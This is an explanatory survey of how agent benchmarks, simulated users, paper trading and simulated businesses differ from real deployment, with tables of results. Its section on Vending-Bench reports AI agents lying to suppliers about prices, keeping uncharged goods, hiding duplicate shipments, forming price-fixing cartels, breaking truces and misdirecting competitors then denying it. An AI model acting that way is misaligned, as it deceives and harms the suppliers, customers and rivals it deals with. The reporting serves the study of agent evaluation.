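In a June 2026 paper on the sim-to-real gap, Liu and colleagues report that changes to reward conditions, such as information about a tool's cost, reduce agents' performance the most. They cite *PALADIN* for this, but its experiments concern tools that fail. The finding matches the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite elsewhere.

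Zhou and colleagues took 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks. They applied 22 kinds of disturbance to these tasks to produce 3,522 altered versions, grouped by the four parts of the agent's loop.

- For observation, a language model added a few typos to the request, or reworded the request or the descriptions of the tools.
- For action, the researchers added a second tool with the same name as the correct one but missing or wrong details, or added several similar tools.
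- For transition, they replaced the reply to the model's first tool call with one of six error messages, then scored its next response. The first call failed in every run.
- For reward, they added a decoy tool and text about each tool's cost or speed. Many requests also gained a sentence such as "Please use a cost-effective option."

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell. The averages weight all 21 models equally. o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, solved 70.9% of the unaltered tasks.

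| Kind | Change | Average drop | Drop for o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos and rewordings | 3 | 5 |
| Action | Duplicate or similar tools | 15 | 16 |
| Transition | All six errors | 29 | 28 |
| | Unreadable reply | 14 | 4 |
| | Timeout | 15 | 9 |
| | Server error | 23 | 10 |
| | Reply in the wrong format | 30 | 19 |
| | Rate limit | 43 | 64 |
| | Rejected login | 49 | 61 |
| Reward | All cost and speed labels | 41 | 33 |
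| | Correct tool keeps its full name | 31 | 13 |
| | Correct tool has a shortened name | 55 | 60 |

Cost information shows the largest drop in accuracy mainly because some of its tasks used shortened names. In those tasks, the researchers gave the correct tool a shortened name, such as "mut_type.find", and gave the familiar name, "mutation_type.find", to the decoy. Most models chose the familiar name. In the other reward tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 31 points, about the same as the 29 points for failed calls. Within those other tasks, decoys with a suffix like "_Budget" or "_Fast" reduced accuracy by about 36 points, compared with about 26 for decoys with a neutral suffix.

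The drops for action and reward are also less certain than the others. Most of these alterations could not be applied to one of the five source benchmarks, so they cover only some of the 199 original tasks. Each drop is still the accuracy on all 199 tasks minus the accuracy on the altered ones. If the missing tasks were easier than average, the calculated drop is too large. The same problem distorted the comparison of play money and real money on iPredict.

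The figure for failed calls has a different weakness. A model got credit only if it made the correct tool call after the error. That rule makes sense after a timeout on a harmless lookup. But if the login is invalid or expired, the same call will fail again, and after a rate limit the agent should wait. A model that stopped and told the user about the problem scored zero. Without these two error types, the average drop is 21 points instead of 29. The paper describes the differences between error types as small compared with those between models, but o4-mini's drop ranges from 4 to 64 points depending on the error.

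Because the first call always fails, the benchmark measures recovery efficiently but doesn't predict how often a deployed agent will fail. Combining its results with a realistic failure rate gives a rough estimate. After a timeout, o4-mini kept 88% of its normal accuracy. If it recovered that often in a 20-call task where each call had a 2% chance of timing out, it would finish 95% of runs, counting only failures caused by timeouts. After a rate limit error, it kept only 10% of its accuracy, so at the same error rate it would finish 70%. Both figures assume that the agent is as likely to recover in a long task as in a short one.

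Larger models didn't reliably handle failed calls better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 lost 38 points to them, compared with 29 for the 8-billion version. Training on tasks with altered observations, actions and rewards helped somewhat. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way lost 23 points, while a similar model trained on clean tasks lost 32. The researchers attribute this difference to persistence. When the model trained on clean tasks failed to recover, it had stopped without making another tool call 47% of the time, compared with 34% for the other model.

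The benchmark doesn't include tools that report success without doing anything, although Zhou and colleagues also found bug reports about such tools. In one report, an agent clicked the same button at least four times in a row. This kind of fault tests whether an agent checks its results, since no error message prompts it to.

### Clocks that keep running

In most sandboxes, nothing changes while the agent is thinking, so a model can spend two minutes choosing between chairs and still find the same stock and prices. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a smartphone with twelve apps and keeps the clock running while the model generates a response. Messages arrive and appointments change on schedule during that time. *ARE* (2025) describes the platform that makes these events possible.

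One category of tasks has deadlines. For example, an agent must message the colleagues it is due to meet to ask who is ordering the cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The verifier checks that the agent acts within a permitted window around the right time. Another category, execution, requires long series of actions, mostly without deadlines. The table shows how GPT-5 did in both categories at three levels of reasoning.

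| GPT-5's reasoning level | Execution tasks | Tasks with deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

More reasoning helped the agent work out what to do but made it less likely to act on time. The researchers then repeated the tasks with deadlines in an "instant" mode, where the model's responses took no simulated time. GPT-5 at its high reasoning level rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, overtaking Claude Sonnet 4, which rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. A buyer who tested both models in an ordinary sandbox would therefore choose GPT-5 for these tasks, even though it would miss every deadline in deployment.

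The low scores may be partly due to the software around the models, which allowed only one tool call at a time even though some tasks need several actions within a short window. But the researchers also adjusted the clock so that model providers' outages and rate limits didn't count against the agents. A deployed agent wouldn't get that adjustment and could be even later.

All these models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date. Whether more thinking still makes a model late depends on how fast it runs as well as how good it is. A tester therefore has to use the same model, reasoning level and provider as in deployment, because a slower provider could change the result for the same model.

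*Gaia2* also includes a test with random tool failures, changes to how tools work, and distractions such as spam. GPT-5 at its high setting completed 35.4% of these scenarios, compared with an average of 48% over the five ordinary categories. The noisy scenarios came from a smaller subset of the benchmark, so the difference is only a rough measure of how much the noise lowered performance.

### Frozen and live websites

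A website combines several of these frictions. Its pages load slowly, its stock changes, and its owner may block automated visitors. Testers often use a frozen website instead, either a saved copy or an imitation they can reset. Li and colleagues point out that researchers have good methods for checking whether a simulated environment works correctly, but have done much less to study how closely it resembles the real one.

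The shopping comparison by Savadikar and colleagues is one of the few direct checks of a copied site against the live one. In its matched runs, 26.8% ended differently on the copy and the live shop, but chance alone could explain this. If an agent had a 72.5% chance of success on every task, two independent runs on the same site would end differently 40% of the time. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which lowers that figure by an unknown amount. Running the agent twice on each site would show how often outcomes differ by chance.

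A copy of a site made in January keeps January's prices and page layout, so the gap between an agent's scores on the copy and on the live site can grow even if the agent stays the same. The live score can also become wrong. If the stored answer to "find the cheapest desk lamp" is last month's lamp, an agent that finds this month's cheapest lamp is marked wrong. A fair comparison needs a fresh copy, runs on both versions on the same day, and answers checked against the page the agent saw. It should also count blocked visits separately from mistakes.

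### How a language model plays the customer

Most tests of customer service agents use a simulated user, which is a language model prompted to play a customer. The prompt might give the model a name, an order number and a goal, such as exchanging a black chair for a gray one, or getting a refund if no gray chair is available. It usually also includes instructions to write one message at a time, reveal details only when they are needed, invent nothing, and end the conversation once the goal is met.

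The best-studied example is τ-bench, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent talks with a simulated customer, can look up and change records in a database, and must follow the company's policies. A program then compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information. The program does not check the customer's messages, so a simulated customer that behaves strangely can change the score without anyone noticing.

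In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two developers tested their agents with different simulated users, a difference of nearly 9 points could easily decide which agent looks better. The reason for the difference is unclear, because Sonnet 4.5 is much newer than τ-bench and its training data may have included the tasks.

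### Real people in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks. To cover a range of difficulty, they picked three tasks that GPT-4o had never solved in five attempts with a simulated user, three that it had solved once, and so on up to three that it had solved every time.

With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. This isn't comparable with the 67.8% above, because the 18 tasks are harder on average. With simulated users, the success rate averages 50% over the six levels of difficulty by construction, so the overall gap is only about 5 points. The average gap at a single level was much larger, at 15.1 points. This figure is the expected calibration error, the average absolute difference between the success rates with people and with simulated users at each level.

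The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it had never solved with a simulated user, and with only 39.0% on the tasks it had solved with a simulated user three times out of five. The researchers conclude that simulated users make agents look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones.

Chance probably explains part of the improvement on the hardest tasks. An agent that solves a task one time in five will fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time. Researchers who select tasks with five failures and rerun them should therefore expect some successes, even with the same simulated user. The fall from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way, but it is based on only three tasks.

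Success also varied by customer group, at 50.6% for white Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. The simulated users also represented the first group better, with a calibration error of 11.7 points against 20.3 for the second. The difference in success was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the study had only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group. Among people aged 18 to 34, success was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. A company whose customers mostly belong to one group could therefore see a different gap than the overall average suggests.

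### Measuring how human a simulated user is

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on all 165 tasks of τ-bench. The agent was always GPT-5.2, and three people attempted each task. The study's User-Sim Index is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 100. Four compare users' communication style, how much information they give at once, how they ask for and express clarity, and how they react to errors. The fifth compares the agent's success rates, and the sixth compares the ratings users gave afterwards.

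For each detail of behavior, the study calculates

200 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is how often the simulated user does something and H how often people do it. Equal rates score 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. Short messages made up 29.0% of what people wrote but only 1.0% of what GPT-4o wrote, for a score of 7.

The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, and small models trained specifically to simulate users did worse than most general ones.

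A simulated user can have a higher index and still predict success less accurately. GPT-4o was one of the least human in style, with a score of 31.5, yet its calibration error was only 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a higher index but an error of 17.2 points. Testers should therefore look at the calibration error if they want to know how often an agent will succeed, and at the other scores if they want to know how pleasant it is to deal with.

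### Easy customers and confused ones

The agent succeeded with 63.6% of people and at higher rates with most general-purpose simulated users, up to 77.8%, probably because the simulated users were more cooperative. A person might open with "Hi, I need help with a return", while a simulated user often gives a full name, email address, order number and purchase date, so the agent doesn't have to ask the right questions or work with an incomplete answer. When something went wrong, people also complained, for example by calling a fee ridiculous, whereas simulated users tended to politely suggest another approach.

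Other flaws in simulated users make the agent's task harder. Agents succeeded less often with all four models trained to imitate users than with human users. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following the complicated role, not to greater realism. One of these models sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear. An agent that takes "I think I might want to return this" as a reason to wait could fail a task it would have completed with a more decisive customer.

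These opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vague answers from real customers cause 10% of runs to fail, and that a simulated user never gives a vague answer but ruins 8% of runs by forgetting part of its request. The two success rates differ by only 2 points. A developer who concludes from this small gap that the simulation is accurate would see no need to teach the agent to handle vague answers, and might try to fix failures that no real customer would cause.

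Better instructions don't necessarily solve the problem. In a test on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini was given a prompt rewritten to make it behave more like the people in the study. Some of its habits became more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 18 points to 29. This was one small attempt, and training on conversations with real customers might work better.

Simulated users can also rate agents more generously than people do. After a conversation, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the rating scale, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

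People also disagree with the program that scores τ-bench. They judged the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations the program had failed, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it had passed. Either can be wrong, since a customer can't see the database and may believe in a refund that never happened, while the program can reject a solution that satisfied the customer.

The program's rule can also make fault injection results misleading. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline tasks. This can happen when the correct outcome is an unchanged database, for example because the policy forbids a refund. The database also stays unchanged when all of an agent's calls fail, so on such tasks a broken tool can look like a correct refusal. A tester should first run a do-nothing agent and remove or rewrite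 the tasks it passes.

Simulating users with several models protects against the quirks of any one model, but not against habits the models share. Caban argues that when a conversation is distorted, agreement among raters reflects only the distortion. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

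The people in both studies were also playing a role, with no broken chair and nothing to lose if the agent refused a refund. A customer with money at stake might argue longer, give up sooner or lie about when the chair broke. Both studies therefore measured the gap between simulated users and people acting as customers, and the gap between simulated users and real customers could be larger.

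## Trading on paper and trading with live orders

Investors have long used a kind of sandbox called paper trading. A program gives the trader an imaginary account and fills each order at a real market price, either current or historical, but sends nothing to an exchange. Historical prices are a poor test of language models because the models' training data already includes what happened, as when a model is asked how it would have traded in March 2020 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

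A paper account that uses real prices looks more realistic than it is, because a recorded price is only what somebody else paid, and a trader who sends a live order may not get it.

### What a trade costs

A purchase followed by a sale is called a round trip. Its return after costs is

r_net = r_gross − f − s − d − m

Here r_gross is the change in the recorded price, f the exchange's fees on both orders, s the spread, d the cost of delay and m the market impact. The spread is the gap between the highest price any buyer is offering and the lowest price any seller will accept. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 2 to 5 cents in many prediction markets. An agent that pays 50 cents for a contract it could resell for only 48 immediately loses 4% of what it paid. Delay costs money if the price moves against the agent between its decision and the trade. Market impact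 is the price change caused by the agent's own order, since a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers. Slippage is the gap between the price a trader expected and the price they got.

Unfilled orders can turn a paper profit into a live loss, even though they have no cost to subtract. Suppose an agent offers 50 cents for each of 100 contracts, and half then rise to 54 cents while the other half fall to 47. On paper, the agent buys all 100 and gains an average of 0.5 cents per contract. In a live market, other traders readily sell the contracts that are about to fall but keep many of those about to rise. If the agent buys all 50 of the falling contracts but only 25 of the rising ones, it loses an average of 0.67 cents per contract. This problem, known as adverse selection, produces a feasibility error.

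Small costs matter because they recur. If a strategy reinvests all its money each time and gains 0.08% per round trip before costs, its paper return after 500 round trips is 1.0008⁵⁰⁰ − 1, or 49%. With costs of 0.12% per round trip, the strategy loses 18%. More trading therefore raises its paper return but increases its loss in deployment.

That calculation assumes an agent facing the costs would make the same trades. Suppose 100 of the 500 opportunities gain 0.20% each and the other 400 gain 0.05%, which still averages 0.08%. An agent that can tell them apart and knows the costs would take only the first 100.

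| | Round trips | Gross gain on each | Cost of each | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On paper | 500 | 0.08% | none | +49% |
| Same trades, costs deducted later | 500 | 0.08% | 0.12% | −18% |
| Agent knows the costs | 100 | 0.20% | 0.12% | +8% |

Deducting the costs afterwards corrects a scoring error of 67 percentage points, but a tester who did only that would reject an agent that could have made money if someone had told it about the fees.

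### How far an order moves the price

Traders usually split a large order into pieces. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) states a rule for how far the price moves, on average, between the first piece and the last:

I = Y · D · √(Q/V)

Q is the size of the whole order, V the day's trading volume, D the typical daily price move, and Y a constant that is usually near 1. If a stock typically moves 2% in a day, buying 1% of the day's volume raises the price by about 0.2%, and buying 4% raises it by about 0.4%. On average, the buyer pays less than the full increase, because the early pieces of the order trade before the price has moved far.

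The square-root law of price impact fits many markets. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) surveyed the whole Tokyo Stock Exchange and found exponents close to one half, and *Market Impact* (2022) cites evidence from Bitcoin. The explanation for the law is still disputed, according to *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025).

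*Co-impact* (2018) found that the price-impact rule works fairly well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of the volume traded and breaks down outside that range. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) adds that the rule holds only if the trader executes the order neither very fast nor very slowly. The rule also describes an average. Ordinary price movements are much larger than the impact of a single order, as *Order flow and price formation* (2021) notes, so a tester can't measure the impact from one trade.

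For an agent with $10,000 in a heavily traded stock, the effect of its own orders on the price is negligible, and fees and spreads matter more. But in a prediction market, an agent might spend $1,500 on a contract with $5,000 of daily trading. That is 30% of the volume, too large a share for the rule to apply, so the tester would need a record of the offers available at that moment.

### Crypto and stocks with real money

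In the best-known live trial, Alpha Arena, the startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures from October 18 to November 3, 2025. The models could bet on rising or falling prices and hold positions worth up to 20 times their capital. All six received the same prompt and price data, and none received news. Nof1 describes the design in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*.

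Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 gained 5%. The other four lost money, though reports differ on how much. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives losses of 31% to 63%, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also reports a 63% loss for GPT-5, the worst performer. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* includes balances posted by Nof1's founder, which imply losses of 42% to 59% for the same four.

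Borrowing makes fees larger relative to the account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once bought $67,000 of bitcoin with an account worth $10,259. At the 0.12% used above, a round trip of that size costs $80, or 0.8% of the account. Fees also add up with the number of trades. Sina reports 43 trades for Qwen and 238 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each was a round trip the size of the whole account, fees at the same rate would have cost Qwen 5% of its account and Gemini 25%. The real positions varied, so this only shows that costs could explain a good part of Gemini's loss.

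Nof1 held a second contest in late 2025, in which eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks. The contest had four versions with different instructions or limits, and each model had a $10,000 account in each version for about two weeks. The 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money, and only 6 made a profit. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 35% in the version that showed the models their rivals' results. It made 158 trades there, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. None of the four versions changed the fees. Season 2, which will mainly test Nof1's own model, had not started by late November 2026.

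In a much larger trial, DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 agents traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days with their users' money. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports about $20 million in trades, all by agents built on one Qwen3 model. Every purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so a token had to rise 4.8% before an agent could sell it without a loss. Users who set their agents' controls and never used the chat did best among the active groups, but only 41% of them finished in profit.

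This trial also exposed a cost that a test of one agent would miss. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. They couldn't communicate, but they ran on the same model and saw the same market. In a market that follows the square-root rule, 1,544 equal orders together move the price about 39 times as far as one. *Co-impact* describes a milder form of this among institutional investors, whose small orders seem to move prices more than the rule predicts because others are trading in the same direction. An earlier simulation with 36,651 agents and play money had similar surges, so the crowding didn't depend on real money.

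### Prediction markets with real money

Zhang and colleagues gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from January 12 to March 9, 2026, and all six lost money.

| Model | Trades | Settled bets that made a profit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | 424 | 51.9% | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −25.9% |
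| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −30.8% |

The model that traded least lost most, so frequent trading doesn't explain the ranking. Claude lost about $3 per trade and Grok 4.1 Fast about $24. Spreads and fees could account for much of Claude's loss, but Grok 4.1 Fast's probably reflects bad forecasts, since it won so few of its bets. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were about the weather, so the models' losses are not independent evidence.

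The same six models traded real money on Polymarket from February 9 to March 9 and lost 1.1% on average, while their Kalshi accounts fell by about another 12% between mid-February and March 9. The models could search for their own markets on Polymarket but had a fixed list on Kalshi. One model made no Polymarket trades and another made 18, so some of the difference may come from betting less.

To profit, an agent must forecast well and find a price that is wrong by more than the cost of trading. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the *Prophet Arena* benchmark, in which leading models matched the market's accuracy but failed to break even. The paper's own Raven-Agent made only $53.92 on Polymarket over 20 predictions.

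Replaying the agent's archived forecasts on paper with five rules for choosing bets and stakes gave returns from −55.5% to +15.9%. On one set of 42 bets, equal stakes lost 4.7%, while stakes that grew with the agent's expected advantage gained 15.9%. The replay's profit formula leaves out fees. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%, so the profit is weak evidence of skill.

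### Which costs the paper benchmarks count

*LiveTradeBench* and *StockBench* leave out all the costs in the formula above. For *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) gave 21 models live prices and news for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025. Each day, each model chose how to divide its money, and the program rebalanced the portfolio at current prices without deducting anything. They assumed that the agents' orders would not move prices, which is reasonable for small accounts in large stocks but less certain on Polymarket.

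All 21 models made money on stocks, between 1.8% and 6.3%, which suggests that the gains came from the overall market. Only four made money on Polymarket, and the best gained 20.5%. If that model had replaced a tenth of its portfolio each day, at contract prices near 50 cents with a spread of 2 cents, the spread alone would have cost it 0.4% a day, or 18% over the test, and turned the gain into a loss of about 1%.

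Yu and colleagues estimated the effect of delay by giving each agent the portfolio it had chosen some days earlier. This lowered returns by about 2 percentage points on Polymarket, while a two-day delay made almost no difference with stocks. This is useful evidence about slow decisions, but we can learn little from it about the seconds between an order and its execution.

*StockBench* uses recorded prices from March to June 2025. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave each model an imaginary $100,000 to trade 20 large US stocks over 82 trading days, and filled every affordable order at the opening price. Returns ranged from −2.8% to +2.5%, while buying all the stocks and holding them returned 0.4%. In the abstract, they emphasize that most models struggled to beat this baseline, but 8 of the 13 had higher returns.

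The best model led the baseline by 2.1 percentage points. At a trading cost of 0.12% per round trip, replacing the whole portfolio about 18 times would have erased that lead. Large stocks can cost less to trade, so the model might have kept some of it.

Some simulations include more market detail. *PolyBench*, which Wang and colleagues also describe, records the offers available in each market as well as the price, so it can estimate what an order of a given size would cost. Most models tested on it lost money.

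### The same model on paper and live

None of these studies ran the same model with the same instructions on paper and live over the same period, so they can't measure the sim-to-real gap for trading. *Prediction Arena* comes close, but it tested four newer models on paper, for only three days. Paper orders always went through, while the exchange often rejected live orders because nobody would trade at the requested price. On Kalshi's prices, the three paper models that traded returned between −4.1% and +1.2%.

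Several models appear in both *LiveTradeBench* and Alpha Arena's first contest, so readers may want to compare their results. Where reports of the live results differ, the table gives both.

| Model | Stocks, on paper | Polymarket, on paper | Crypto, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +2.5% | −4.7% | +5% |
| Grok 4 | +4.3% | +7.4% | −45% or −58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.0% | −35.2% | −57% or −46% |
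| GPT-5 | +5.3% | −24.0% | −63% or −59% |

Three of the four models did far worse with real money, and DeepSeek did better. But the live contest used different assets, lasted 17 days and let the models borrow heavily, so even GPT-5's drop of more than 60 points doesn't measure the effect of what paper trading leaves out.

A proper comparison would start a live agent and a paper copy at the same moment. The tester would also calculate what the live agent's orders would have returned at paper prices. The difference between that figure and the live agent's actual return would be the cost of execution. Any difference between that figure and the paper copy's return would come from changed behavior or luck, which repeated runs could separate.

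### Fees that change how often an agent trades

The clearest evidence that fees affect behavior comes from development work. In Nof1's early runs, the agents took quick, tiny profits that fees erased. The models evidently didn't correct this themselves, and Nof1 responded by asking for fewer, larger positions and an exit plan for each, among other changes. In a paper test without fees, those profits would have counted as successes, and the developers would have had no reason to change the prompt.

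DX Terminal Pro's developers had the opposite problem. Before the launch, their agents often passed up opportunities they had noticed because of the 2.3% fee. Barton and colleagues found that the agents cited one sentence about the fee in 3% of their written reasoning when it was in the eighth paragraph of the prompt and in 74% when it was in the first, with the same wording, model and market. Fees were the main reason for 32.5% of decisions not to trade. That share fell below 10% after the developers presented the fee alongside the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%.

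So a sandbox can charge the right fee and still produce the wrong behavior if its prompt describes the fee differently than the deployment prompt does. These tests changed the description but not the fee, though, and used another language model to sort the agents' reasons. None of them ran the same agent at several fee levels to see how often it traded at each.

Other things can change trading frequency at least as much. Qwen went from 43 trades in Alpha Arena's first contest to 1,418 in one version of the second, which had a different market and different instructions. In a six-week test in live markets, the University of Hong Kong found that acting more often did not necessarily improve results.

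### Luck over a few weeks

Short trials are a poor measure of skill, whether the money is real or not. If an agent with no skill holds a coin that moves about 2.5% on a typical day, in a position worth five times its account, the account moves about 12.5% a day. Over 17 days, chance alone typically moves the account by about √17 times as much, or 52%. Most of the spread in returns in Alpha Arena's first contest could therefore be luck.

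The stopping date matters for the same reason. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on Kalshi on February 6, after 25 days, so a trial that ended then would have shown a profit. On February 11 it lost 9% in about five hours, when several related bets went wrong together, and it finished down 20%.

A contest with more entrants is also more likely to have at least one that profits by luck. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 trading contests for AI models, and ThinkAdvisor reports that every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. If eight models each have an independent 25% chance of a lucky profit, the chance that at least one profits is about 90%.

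Repeating a test shows how much results vary between runs, and it is much easier to do on paper. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times in *StockBench*. GPT-OSS-120B's returns had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points, while the best and worst models' average returns differed by only 5.3 points. A live contest can't replay the same weeks, though a tester with enough money could run several accounts at once.

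Costs are much easier to measure than skill. If returns on single trades have a standard deviation of 1%, a tester needs about 625 independent trades before an average gain of 0.08% is two standard errors above zero. The fee is known before the first trade, and a few dozen small live orders may be enough to roughly estimate the spread and how often orders fail.

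## AI-run businesses in simulation and in the real economy

A trading agent needs little more than a price and someone willing to trade, but an agent that runs a shop also has to find suppliers, attract customers, settle complaints and open accounts on other people's websites. Developers have tested agents on this work in a simulated year and in real businesses, some of which ran for only one to three days. The best simulated businesses turn $500 into about $15,000, while most of the real ones have lost money.

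### A simulated year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the agent-testing company Andon Labs, gives an AI agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, then emails them to negotiate prices and place orders. The goods arrive at a storage space, sometimes late, and the agent moves them to the machine. A program calculates sales from the price, the day of the week, the season, the weather and other factors. Card payments reach the agent's account within a day, but the agent has to collect cash from the machine.

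In Andon Labs' simulation, some suppliers overcharge or offer one thing and deliver another, and even reliable ones can go out of business. Customers can demand refunds at any time. The company added these difficulties after running real vending machines. A full run of the simulation takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count. The agent pays a daily fee of $2 for the location, or $730 a year. An agent that did nothing would use up its starting $500 in 250 days, and the run would end once it had missed the fee for more than ten days in a row.

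In the September 2026 listing, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,514.70 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,181.87. The top models bought their stock cheaply and kept working at a steady rate all year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page also lists scores, but those come from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so they are not an independent measurement.

Counting the fee for running the model can change how these scores compare. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a simulated year costs $810 in provider fees with GPT-6 Astra but only $104 with GPT-6 Sol, whose balance averaged $14,428. If those fees came out of the balance, Astra's lead would shrink from about $1,090 to about $380. That is less than the ±$1,074 margin the listing gives for Astra's average alone, so a buyer would have little reason to prefer Astra.

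Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents have machines at the same location. They can undercut one another, trade or cooperate, but each gets its own score. The table compares three models' average balances over six solo runs with their average balances over four Arena games against each other.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
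| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Competition lowered every model's balance, and the two richer models lost the most. GPT-6 Sol stayed well ahead, while Opus 5.5 passed Grok 4.7 by only $164, which could easily be luck in four games. A sandbox without rivals would therefore have overstated how much money these agents make in a shared market, but GPT-6 Sol would still have ranked first.

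### Fake quotes and broken cartels

Andon Labs reads the agents' reasoning, notes and emails as well as their balances. Models often misremember prices, so the company counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it deliberately made the number up.

By this standard, Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another, after its supplier refused a discount, it told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the competitor matched them. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

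The Arena adds opportunities to collude. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to agree on a minimum price of $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to "management" and demanded a fine or disqualification. The management address sent the same noncommittal reply to every message and never intervened.

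TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. It refunded customers a total of $8.54 over six runs. At one point it identified price fixing as a possible violation of US antitrust law, but it later moved toward similar schemes.

Earlier Claude models had behaved similarly. Opus 4.6 deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start a price-fixing scheme in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

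Misconduct varies too much between versions to be a fixed trait of one developer's models. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Models also don't need to lie to score well. GPT-6 Astra has the highest balance of all, and Andon Labs never saw it lie.

Still, the simulation leaves out many of the checks that would make misconduct less profitable in the real economy. A real supplier can ask a competitor whether a quote is genuine. A customer who is refused a refund can ask the card company to reverse the charge, and a regulator can fine a cartel. Some of the money in these balances may therefore come from strategies that would fail in deployment (a feasibility error), but nobody has measured how much.

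### Shops with customers close by

Before building Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs worked with Anthropic on *Project Vend*, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small physical store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The store was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the store for an hourly fee.

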